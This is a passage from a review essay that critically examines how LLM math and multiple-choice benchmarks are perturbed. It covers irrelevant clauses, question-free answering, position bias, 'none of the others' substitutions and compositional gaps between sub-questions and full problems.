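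The researchers argued that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, perhaps because similar statements in the training data did call for an operation. To help the models, they then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. This made little difference to some models, but others that had been weaker on GSM8K improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the improvement notable but do not explain it. The weaker models may have copied the steps from the examples, which would produce the right answer without the models having to judge whether the clause was relevant.

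GSM-NoOp had no control for the effect of adding a clause of any kind, so its drops in accuracy could come from the extra length, the extra number or the operation the clause suggests.

### Varying one property at a time

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, studied the amount of irrelevant information. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, represents each problem as a network of quantities, such as the number of supermarkets of each kind on a campus, with links showing which quantities depend on which others. A program marks the chain of quantities needed for the answer and attaches others that can't change the answer, because nothing in the chain depends on them. It then turns the network into sentences in a shuffled order.

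The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. For five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

These figures measure *step accuracy*, which requires every line of the written solution to be correct. Final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 4 × 4 is 1. This keeps the numbers small, but it isn't how people normally count objects such as supermarkets. GPT-4.1 got at least one step wrong in 74% of five-step problems with only one distractor, so much of its difficulty may have come from the required format or the modular arithmetic.

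Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and report that δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from about 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step problems. The five-step value doesn't fit their own step accuracies. With a δ of 0.49, an error rate of 57% with one distractor would grow to 57 × 15^0.49, or about 215%, with fifteen, but the observed rate was 81%. Those two observed rates give a δ of about 0.13. The conclusion may still be right, but the reported δ of 0.49 is not good evidence for it.

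The type of distractor seems to matter more than its length. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, supplied the controls that GSM-NoOp lacked. The original set was never released, so they made their own. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one that was plausible but did not affect the answer. They then wrote a filler clause that used the same number in a purely descriptive remark, and another filler without a number. These are the losses in percentage points, compared with ordinary GSM-Symbolic variants, when the models reasoned step by step:

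| Added text | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with a number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Irrelevant clause that suggests an operation | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Condition that changes the answer | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

Extra text alone barely lowered scores. A number in a harmless remark lowered them by a few points, and suggesting an operation lowered them by another 12 to 23. The last row comes from Mirzadeh and colleagues' harder templates, where the added condition requires another calculation. All three models did much better when the extra step was needed than when they should have left it out, so the extra work in a longer problem can't explain the failures.

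The size of the effect still depends on who writes the clauses. Gemma 2 9B scored 55.6% on this version and 22.3% on the original GSM-NoOp. The prompts also differed, and the lower score may belong to another version of the model, because the 2024 results appear to contain copying errors. Even so, a score on "irrelevant clauses" is hard to interpret unless readers can see the clauses.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where in the model the error arises. They took problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved with filler but failed with the misleading clause, and replaced its internal state on the failed version with the state from the solved one. This fully corrected the error when done in the first 22 of the model's 80 layers, but had almost no effect by layer 36. Their other experiments suggest that the choice of operations is made between those layers, so the distractor apparently disrupts that choice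 rather than the arithmetic.

They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) that had steered the model away from the distractor. This corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads from other layers corrected 19%, and doubling heads that had steered the model towards the distractor corrected 33%. There is therefore stronger evidence for where the problem occurs than for the role of any particular set of heads. About a fifth of the failures were so fragile that an arbitrary disturbance could fix them.

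### Reasoning models

Longer reasoning reduces the problem but does not always remove it. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla mathematics problems with added distractors. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points. Reasoning models lost less, between 14.2 and 19.9 points, but used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for a person or thing related to the one in the question, which matches the effect of connected characters in GSM-IC. Models are trained on far less text in Bangla than in English, so the losses could be smaller in English.

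Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found almost no loss in a reasoning model on English problems. The study's framework applies seven kinds of change at five levels of severity to the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Two kinds add irrelevant material. *Context interference* inserts plausible sentences on the same topic, and *context load* pads the problem with background that the solver doesn't need. These are the percentages of right answers, with more weight on variants that changed more of the text:

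| Model | Original problems | Context interference | Context load |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 98.0 | 96.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Only GPT-4o mini reached what Golsefid calls a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline. It collapsed at level 1 for context interference and level 3 for context load. General ability can't fully explain this, because Phi-4-mini is weaker on the original problems but lost no accuracy. The two models received different answer-format instructions, which may have contributed.

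The levels are a poor guide to how distracting the text is, because Golsefid assigns them by the share of characters that differ from the original. A long description of the bakery would get a higher level than the short remark about burnt rolls, although Qu and Gomes's results suggest that the remark would hurt performance far more. This could be why GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed at the lowest level of context interference.

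o4-mini's result does not contradict the losses in *DAGGER* or o1-preview's 15-point loss on GSM-NoOp, since Golsefid did not set out to write sentences that suggest an operation. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so whether the newest reasoning models still subtract the small kiwis is an open question.

### When is a clause irrelevant?

A careful reader might also subtract the small kiwis. Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists as including being relevant and giving neither too much nor too little information. A reader with these expectations would assume that the writer mentioned the five small kiwis for a reason, perhaps because Oliver threw them away. The expectation is even stronger in a school problem, which normally contains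 only the information needed to solve it. A model that subtracts five may have learned this convention, in which case its error would be misjudging the writer's intention rather than failing to reason.

People look for such intentions. In an experiment reported in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), 285 participants read remarks that broke Grice's maxims and tended to prefer the implied meaning to the literal one. But the remarks were set in an everyday context, and none came with a question that had a numerical answer.

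One reply to this objection is that an explicit question defines the task. The question in Oliver's problem is how many kiwis he has, and small kiwis still count. People also don't treat every unnecessary detail as a hint. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* points out that speakers often say "the white bird" when "the bird" would be enough, which suggests that listeners do not always infer anything from the extra word.

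This reply works well for the kiwi problem but is weaker for another GSM-NoOp problem, which asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyer is going to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The loaves cost $9 each and the muffins $3, so the difference is $60. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. That is wrong on a literal reading, since the buyer still pays for the donated items. But here the irrelevant condition is part of the question, so a reader could reasonably assume that the question is about only the food the buyer keeps.

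In a third problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The wording again makes the inflation rate look important. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, last year's total, instead of $291. If the model expected the inflation rate to be relevant, that might explain why it used the 10%, but not why it gave last year's total when the question was about the current one.

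If conversational expectations caused most failures, telling the model that some information may be irrelevant should prevent them. When Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each showing that the extra clause should be ignored. Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Expectations therefore seem to explain only part of the failures in these models, which are all old or small. A more direct test would rule out the inference in the story itself, for example by adding that Oliver kept the small kiwis and counted them with the rest. If a model still subtracted five, a reasonable guess about the writer's intention could not explain the error.

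An irrelevant clause can still affect how a reader understands the problem. In one GSM-IC item, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver must find Jessica's current age. The added sentence says that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is still 24, but the addition implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born, and a solver who noticed this might suspect a mistake in the problem.

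Extra context can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top answers included "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the main language of Russia is Russian, the top answers shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence contains no fact about Argentina, but it makes clear what kind of answer the writer wants.

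The papers on GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC report no human scores on their variants. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults on other problems, so a small drop would be normal for people too. Without human scores, we can't tell whether o1-preview's 15-point drop is larger than an attentive reader's would be.

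### Why one-way entailment is not enough

Golsefid used a language model to generate the variants, so it is important to check that the additions are irrelevant. One check accepts a variant only if the new text entails the original. This catches rewrites that contradict or drop a fact, but not added facts that change the answer.

The answer to the item about Janet's ducks is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18. If we add the sentence "She breaks two eggs on the way to the market," every original sentence is still true, so the new text entails the old. But she now has only seven eggs to sell and makes $14. If the answer key still lists $18, a model that reasons correctly gets no credit.

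Requiring entailment in both directions would not help, because a distractor always adds something that the original doesn't state. This requirement would reject the broken eggs, but it would also reject the harmless cows from the earlier variant of this item.

Golsefid's framework has two further checks. The first confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still present. The added text about broken eggs would pass this check, since 16, 3, 4 and $2 all remain. The second asks a language model whether the added text is irrelevant or non-essential, so only this check could reject the broken eggs. Golsefid acknowledges that future work should compare the automatic judgements with human ones.

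The judge could be wrong in either direction. If it accepted the broken eggs, which change the answer, models would look more distractible than they are. If it decided that the kiwis' small size mattered, it would reject a valid and unusually hard distractor, and models would look more robust than they are. o4-mini's scores of 96.6% and 99.0% suggest that few accepted variants have a wrong answer key, unless the model and the judge make the same mistakes. The scores don't measure how many of the hardest distractors the judge removed.

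## Removing the question and altering the answer options

Researchers can also remove information that the answer depends on. A model that sees only the options of a multiple-choice question, and not the question itself, should do no better than guessing. If it scores above chance, the options contain clues to the answer, as the hypotheses did when Gururangan and colleagues hid the premises from their classifier.

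With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. Always choosing the most common correct position is a stronger baseline. For example, if B is correct for 28% of the items, a model that always answers B scores 28%. Neither baseline accounts for the content of the options, and *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) questions whether random guessing is an appropriate baseline for language models.

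### Choices without a question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag items, after 5 to 25 solved examples that also omitted the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always chose the most frequent answer position. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so models may be able to tell many of them apart by style alone.

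To check for memorisation, the researchers showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options or with no options. Only remembering the letter of the right answer could help with these prompts, and the models beat the baseline just once, by a small margin. But the prompts can't detect a model that remembers the wording of the right answer, because that memory helps only when the real options are shown.

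Comparing the options also helped. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four. Seeing all four lets a model notice, for example, that one option is an even number and the other three are odd.

A model may also infer the missing question from the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It could also infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't degrade, and choose the can on that basis. This inference uses knowledge that the item was probably meant to test.

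Balepur and colleagues asked models to write the missing question and then answer it. They read 50 cases in which Llama 2 answered an ARC item correctly this way, and in 18 of them its question had the same meaning as the original. They also read 50 cases in which it answered incorrectly, and none of its questions matched the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the successes, but probably well under half.

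### What reasoning models write

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Every model scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. If GPT-5 worked out some answers from the options and guessed among four options for the rest, it worked out about 41% of the answers.

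Written reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was removed, compared with 25 or 27 when it was present (the paper gives both figures). More reasoning effort raised GPT-5 mini's score without the question only slightly. Better reasoning evidently doesn't make models much better at answering without the question, but the newest model tested was GPT-5, so this may not hold for models released in 2026.

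The researchers also sorted 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC items by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model got the item right, compared with 9% when it got the item wrong.

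That contrast would also appear if the models first chose an option, by whatever method, and then made up a question to fit it, because a question written around the right answer is more likely to resemble the original. A model could also recall the question from training, which Balepur and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. The explanations did pass some standard checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its explanation more than 90% of the time, but an explanation can match a choice even if the model didn't use that reasoning to make it.

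*BenchMarker* uses the distinction when flagging faulty items. It reports a shortcut only if models solve the item from the options alone and the question they infer doesn't match the real one. This is fairer than counting every success as a fault, but some flags will be due to luck. The toolkit takes a majority vote of three models, which would be correct on about 16% of four-option items if the models guessed independently.

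Benchmark designers may be able to remove a cue once they can see it. One ARC item asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, because the other options belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This single case doesn't show how often such a repair would work.

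### When the model can see the question

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with a contrast set of 820 questions drawn from commonsense benchmarks whose options reveal a lot about the answers. It found no sign that the 12 models tested relied on shortcuts in the options when the question was also present. A high score without the question therefore doesn't mean that shortcuts account for the same share of a model's ordinary score.

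A benchmark can still contain shortcuts even if models score poorly without the question. For example, a model might choose the option that shares the most words with the question, which it can't do when the question is missing.

The opposite test keeps the question and hides the options. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025), a model answered the question freely, and a second model, which could not see the question, matched that answer to one of the options. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Phi-4 scored 58.1% in the usual format and 47.5% in the new one, with GPT-4o as the second model. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 20.7% to 35.3%.

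Phi-4's fall makes sense if the options had helped it recognise or eliminate answers. Llama's rise is harder to interpret because its score in the usual format, 20.7%, is below chance, which suggests that the format caused it some other difficulty. The matching model may also have contributed to the scores, since it was given the options and a rough hint about the question, and models can beat chance with even less. Yan and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing exaggerates the differences between models, since the gap between the best and worst fell from 37.4 points to 12.1. Some of that narrowing could come from GPT-4o's help with the weaker answers.

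### Preference for a position or a letter

Shuffling the options changes only the position of the correct answer, without removing any information. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same position. The first-generation Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the correct answer was at C (74.2%) and worst when it was at D (60.9%).

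This doesn't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first place in the list, since A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters in some tests and removing them in others. Two imaginary models that can't solve the item and follow only their preference would respond like this:

| Labels, from top to bottom | Model that prefers the letter A | Model that prefers the first place |
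|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Chooses the first option | Chooses the first option |
| C, A, D, B | Chooses the second option | Chooses the first option |
| No letters | Has no preference | Chooses the first option |

The study measured accuracy separately for items whose right answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. This should be near zero for a model that doesn't prefer any option. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with the letters removed, so the model mostly preferred certain letters rather than their positions. Removing the letters reduced the bias in most of the 20 models tested, but several still had a marked preference for a position.

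Without letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote out the whole option, while for the open models the researchers compared how probable each option's text was. Some of the change may come from this difference in how models answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that studies of this bias had looked only at the first token of the answer, and argues that, judged by the text they write, instruction-tuned models are more robust than those studies suggest.

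*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) swapped the right answer into each of the four positions in a test of teaching knowledge. Some models were biased against D, but D was always the last option, so we can't tell whether they avoided the letter or the position. The models' ordinary scores were very close to their averages over the four arrangements, because the right answers in the original test were spread about evenly across the positions. A preference for one position can therefore cause many errors on individual items without changing the total score much, if the answer key is balanced.

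### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. A model that has merely learned to associate the question with the old answer can't find it any more. They tested 16 models on MMLU and on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. These are some of the results for MMLU in English:

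| Model | Original items | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

The average score fell from 66% to 30%. The paper's main reported losses, 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, are averages of each model's relative loss.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models rely on memory, citing the larger drop on the public benchmark as evidence. But the two sets cover different subjects, so the difference could have other causes. They also say that models lost more in each set's original language, which the models are more likely to have seen. In their averages, however, the drops were slightly larger in translation. The drop on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and the drop on the private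 questions was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are tiny, but they don't support the memory explanation.

The replacement also changes the task. In the original item, a model only needs to find one option more convincing than the other three. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models often choose this way, without regarding the other options as wrong. To choose "none of the others", the model has to reject all three remaining options. If it correctly rejects each with a probability of 90%, and the judgements are independent, it succeeds on only 73% of the items, so its score can fall that far even if it has memorised nothing.

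People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an experiment in which this change lowered students' average score from 61.4% to 41.8%. In their own tests of 28 models on MMLU, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, a slightly smaller relative loss than the students'. The comparison is loose because the students took a different test, but since their scores also fell, a large drop is poor evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

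When Tam and colleagues replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", scores hardly changed, so its presence alone does not explain the losses when it replaced the correct option. Those losses were much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it is missing, but in business ethics it has to weigh options that may all be partly right. Once the best option is gone, the next best may be a defensible choice.

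Many models also seem biased against this option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% it would get by guessing, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is seldom right in exams. Tam and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B on such items, using pairs of good and bad answers. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. Much of the gain may come from the model choosing the phrase more often.

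*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) limits this problem by replacing a random option with "none of the above", which is then sometimes right but more often wrong. A model gains little by always choosing or avoiding it. The method leaves items unchanged if more than one option is partly correct, as in about a fifth of MMLU. Across six benchmarks, 18 open models lost about 12 points on average.

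Sánchez Salido and colleagues asked for only the answer letter, which gives most models no chance to work through the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked for step-by-step reasoning on 68 medical exam questions, after a clinician had confirmed that "none of the other answers" was correct for each. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The reasoning models fell much less, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The size of these drops is uncertain because there were so few questions, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

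Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. This claim is too strong, since a doctor may know that reassurance is the best response to a patient without being sure that every alternative is wrong.

### Adding options and pairing questions

Extra wrong options make an item harder to guess, but absurd ones should not mislead anyone who knows the subject. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) added city names to the answer options in WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons. One item asks which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. The original options were cranial, spinal, abdominal and pleural, and the added ones included Kyoto, Minsk and Lagos. With 10 options instead of 4, scores fell by 9 to 13% of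 their original value, and with 26 options by 11 to 17%. They shuffled the options to control for position.

Most of this loss probably comes from handling a long list, for example from a bias toward certain labels or from linking the right text to the wrong number. Ignorance of biology can't explain it, because a model that can't locate the pituitary gland can still rule out Kyoto. Worse odds when guessing can't explain much of it either. A model that can answer 80% of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest would score 85% with four options and 82% with ten, a relative loss of under 4%.

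The saved answers could help test this. If models chose cities, they had trouble with the format. If they chose wrong body cavities more often than before, the longer list had somehow interfered with their knowledge.

Ivanov and Volkov also presented two questions together and asked for both answers at once. They did this with WMDP-bio, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Scores fell on all three benchmarks, and fell most on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o mini got a third as many right as before.

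How surprising these drops are depends on the scoring. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, a model that answers 60% of single questions correctly would score 36%, a relative drop of 40%, even if pairing had no effect on its answers. The paper doesn't specify whether its main results count pairs or single questions. A later comparison on WMDP-bio counts single questions and still finds large drops, so scoring by pairs can't be the whole explanation.

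The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions about chemical weapons. Both models improved on the other paired tests, though they still did worse than on single questions. Training on chemistry is unlikely to have taught them much biology, so at least part of the original drop in performance came from the unfamiliar format. Putting four solved pairs in the prompt made no significant difference.

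Ivanov and Volkov propose using both changes to make old benchmarks difficult again. On a version of MMLU that combined the two, larger models scored about the same as on MMLU-Pro, while smaller ones scored below 10%. The two tests may still measure different things. MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU partly because its questions need more reasoning, whereas the altered version presents the old questions in an awkward form. The researchers suspect that the smaller models couldn't decode it.

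They did not test reasoning models, which they expected to be more resistant. Their published prompt for paired questions also forbids any explanation, so a model can't work through the questions one after the other in writing. A drop in performance under those conditions shows that the model can't reliably produce two answers at once, which matters if a product needs it to. Researchers would have to let the model take the questions one at a time to show that it doesn't know the answers.

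## Splitting a problem into sub-questions

A wrong answer to a multi-step problem doesn't show which step went wrong, and a right answer doesn't show that the model carried out every step. Researchers therefore test parts of problems separately. They have four main designs, shown here with the item about Janet, who has 16 eggs, uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each:

| Design | Example | What the result can identify |
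|---|---|---|
| Ask each step alone | "How many eggs does Janet sell?" and, as a separate item, "How much do nine eggs cost at $2 each?" | Whether the model can do a step in isolation |
| Supply one ingredient, such as a fact or a plan | State that Janet sells nine eggs, then ask for her income | Whether the model succeeds once it has that ingredient |
| Join two items | Use Janet's income as a number in another problem | Whether the chain causes more errors than the two parts would on their own |
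| Infer an ability from a transformation | Reword the story and treat any loss as a failure of language understanding | Only that the change matters, unless other evidence ties it to one ability |

### Right answers without the steps

HotpotQA is a reading test whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) splits 1,000 such questions into two sub-questions each. For this example, the sub-questions ask for the name of the film (*End of Days*) and the year the band performed a song for *End of Days* (1999). A program drafted the sub-questions, and annotators checked and corrected them.

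Three question-answering systems of the time each missed at least one sub-question for 50 to 60% of the full questions they got right. These figures use exact match, which counts an answer as wrong if it leaves out "(film)" after a title. With a looser rule, the published counts give 38 to 49%.

Most often, the systems missed the first sub-question and got the second right. For example, one named the wrong Schwarzenegger film, *True Lies*, but still gave the correct year, 1999. Tang and colleagues suggest that the systems found the year by matching "Guns N Roses" to nearby words in the text, a shortcut that doesn't require identifying the film.

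This explanation doesn't fit some of the other failures. On 9 to 17% of all items, a system answered the full question correctly but missed the second sub-question, which has the same answer and should be easier because it names the film. Any method that worked on the full question should have worked on the sub-question too. The unfamiliar form of the short questions is a more likely cause, and it may also have caused some failures on the first sub-question.

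### Right steps and a wrong answer

Models can also show the opposite pattern, where they can do every step but not the whole problem. Press and colleagues (2022) called this the *compositionality gap*. They found it in the GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that required combining two pieces of knowledge. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed it in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks. In one of these tasks, a model may be able to name a book's author and give that author's birth year, but fail to give the birth year when it sees only the book's title.

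The size of the gap depends on the denominator. DFGN, one of Tang and colleagues' systems, answered both sub-questions correctly on 27.9% of items but got the full question wrong on some of these. Those failures were 4.9% of all items, or 18% of the items on which it got both sub-questions right.

The prompts in the 2025 paper are plain input-output pairs, so the model must go straight from title to year. A model that can first write down the author's name may well do better. A gap under these conditions suggests that the model has both facts but can't combine them without writing out the intermediate step, which is a narrower weakness than being unable to combine them at all.

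### Joining two solved problems

Suppose a model solves 90% of one set of problems and 80% of another. A researcher pairs each problem from the first set with one from the second, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. If success on the two problems is independent, the model should get both right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs. If it gets both right in only 60%, the gap between expected and actual performance is 12 percentage points.

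The 72% would be the wrong baseline if the two parts of a pair tend to be hard together. The expected score could be as high as 80%, if the model fails the first part only in pairs where it would also fail the second, or as low as 70%, if it would never fail both parts of the same pair. A score of 60% would still be 10 to 20 points too low, so correlated difficulty alone can't explain it. Pairing the problems at random keeps the expected score close to 72%, because hard problems are then no more likely than easy ones to be paired with other hard problems. When the two parts come from one natural question, random pairing isn't possible, but researchers can run each part several times, multiply the two success rates for each pair and average the products.

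A joined item is also longer, so the model may lose points because the prompt contains two problems, even if it has no trouble with the link. A control can present the same two problems in one prompt without the link, with every number given. If the model got both right in 66% of these prompts, six of the 12 points would come from handling two problems at once and the other six from the link.

A wrong first answer will usually make the final answer wrong even if the model handles the second problem perfectly. The 72% already allows for the usual 10% of errors on the first problem, but the model may make more of them in the longer prompt. Suppose its working shows that it got the first problem right in 80% of the chains and the second right in 75% of those, which gives the 60%. With its usual 80% accuracy on the second problem, it would have scored 64%, so the extra errors on the first problem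 account for eight of the 12 missing points and the weaker performance on the second accounts for four. Researchers need to mark both answers to separate these effects. They also need to measure the second problem alone with the linked number in place, since a larger number could make it harder.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chained GSM8K test questions in this way and used the product of the two separate accuracies as its baseline. Most models tested scored below this baseline. The gap was larger in smaller and cheaper models and in models specialised for mathematics, so two models with similar GSM8K scores could differ considerably on the chained questions.

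The paper attributes the large gaps to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second question. It rejects memorization of GSM8K as the explanation, although memorization could produce such a gap. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would do.

### Supplying the plan and the facts

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests execution alone by giving the model both the knowledge and the plan it needs. It uses a synthetic task to test both standard models and models that reason at length before answering. A hypothetical task of the same kind would list the prices of 20 goods, name one purchase after another and ask for a running total. If the model gets the total wrong, the cause can't be that it didn't know a price or what to do with it.

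Even when a model is given everything it needs, it will fail long tasks more often than short ones. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success and the model never corrects an error, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, that number rises to 138, so a small improvement on single steps can double the length of task a model can complete. To show that length itself makes a model less accurate, researchers have to find that the error rate per step rises as tasks get longer.

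In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model increasing amounts of help with 354 mathematics problems. For each problem, GPT-5.4 wrote a "roadmap" of intermediate steps based on a reference solution. The researchers tested the model on each step alone, then on the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct answers to the steps. The tested model had eight attempts each time, and one right answer counted as a success.

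They also included controls with unsuitable help. These are the numbers of problems solved, by a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained further and, on problems from the AIME competition, by Qwen3-8B itself:

| Help given | Main set, out of 354 | AIME, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 5 |
| General instruction to break the problem down | 96 | 5 |
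| Correct roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers to the steps | 119 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap, correct answers to the steps | 140 | 15 |

The correct roadmap helped, while general advice and the wrong roadmap had little or no effect on the main set. Adding the correct answers helped further on the main set but not on AIME. For these models, choosing the steps seems to have been at least as big an obstacle as carrying them out. But a roadmap can also supply knowledge. If a problem depends on thinking of an unusual quantity to calculate, a step that names the quantity gives away the main idea. The model may have lacked that knowledge rather than the ability to plan.

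The paper's main finding is that, on 33 to 48% of the problems in the set, each of the six models solved every tested step alone but still failed the full problem with all of this help. The range was 24 to 37% after removing problems that a language model had flagged as grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem all eight times after receiving both answers. The smaller of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b, solved the full problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

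Wang, Ma and colleagues call this a "composition gap", but some of the gap may come from models failing on a hard step. They never test the last step alone, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. If the last step requires difficult algebra on the two intermediate results, a model that can't do the algebra will show the same pattern as one that can't combine results.

Supplying the answers to the sub-questions is still much better than comparing a model's results on the sub-questions with its results on the full problem. That comparison often makes a model seem unable to combine steps when it is only unreliable at them, which can't happen when the prompt contains the answers. Suppose that a model solves each of two steps in 20% of attempts. With eight attempts at each step, it has a 69% chance of solving both at least once. But it solves both in the same attempt only 4% of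 the time, so it has a 28% chance of solving the full problem in eight attempts.

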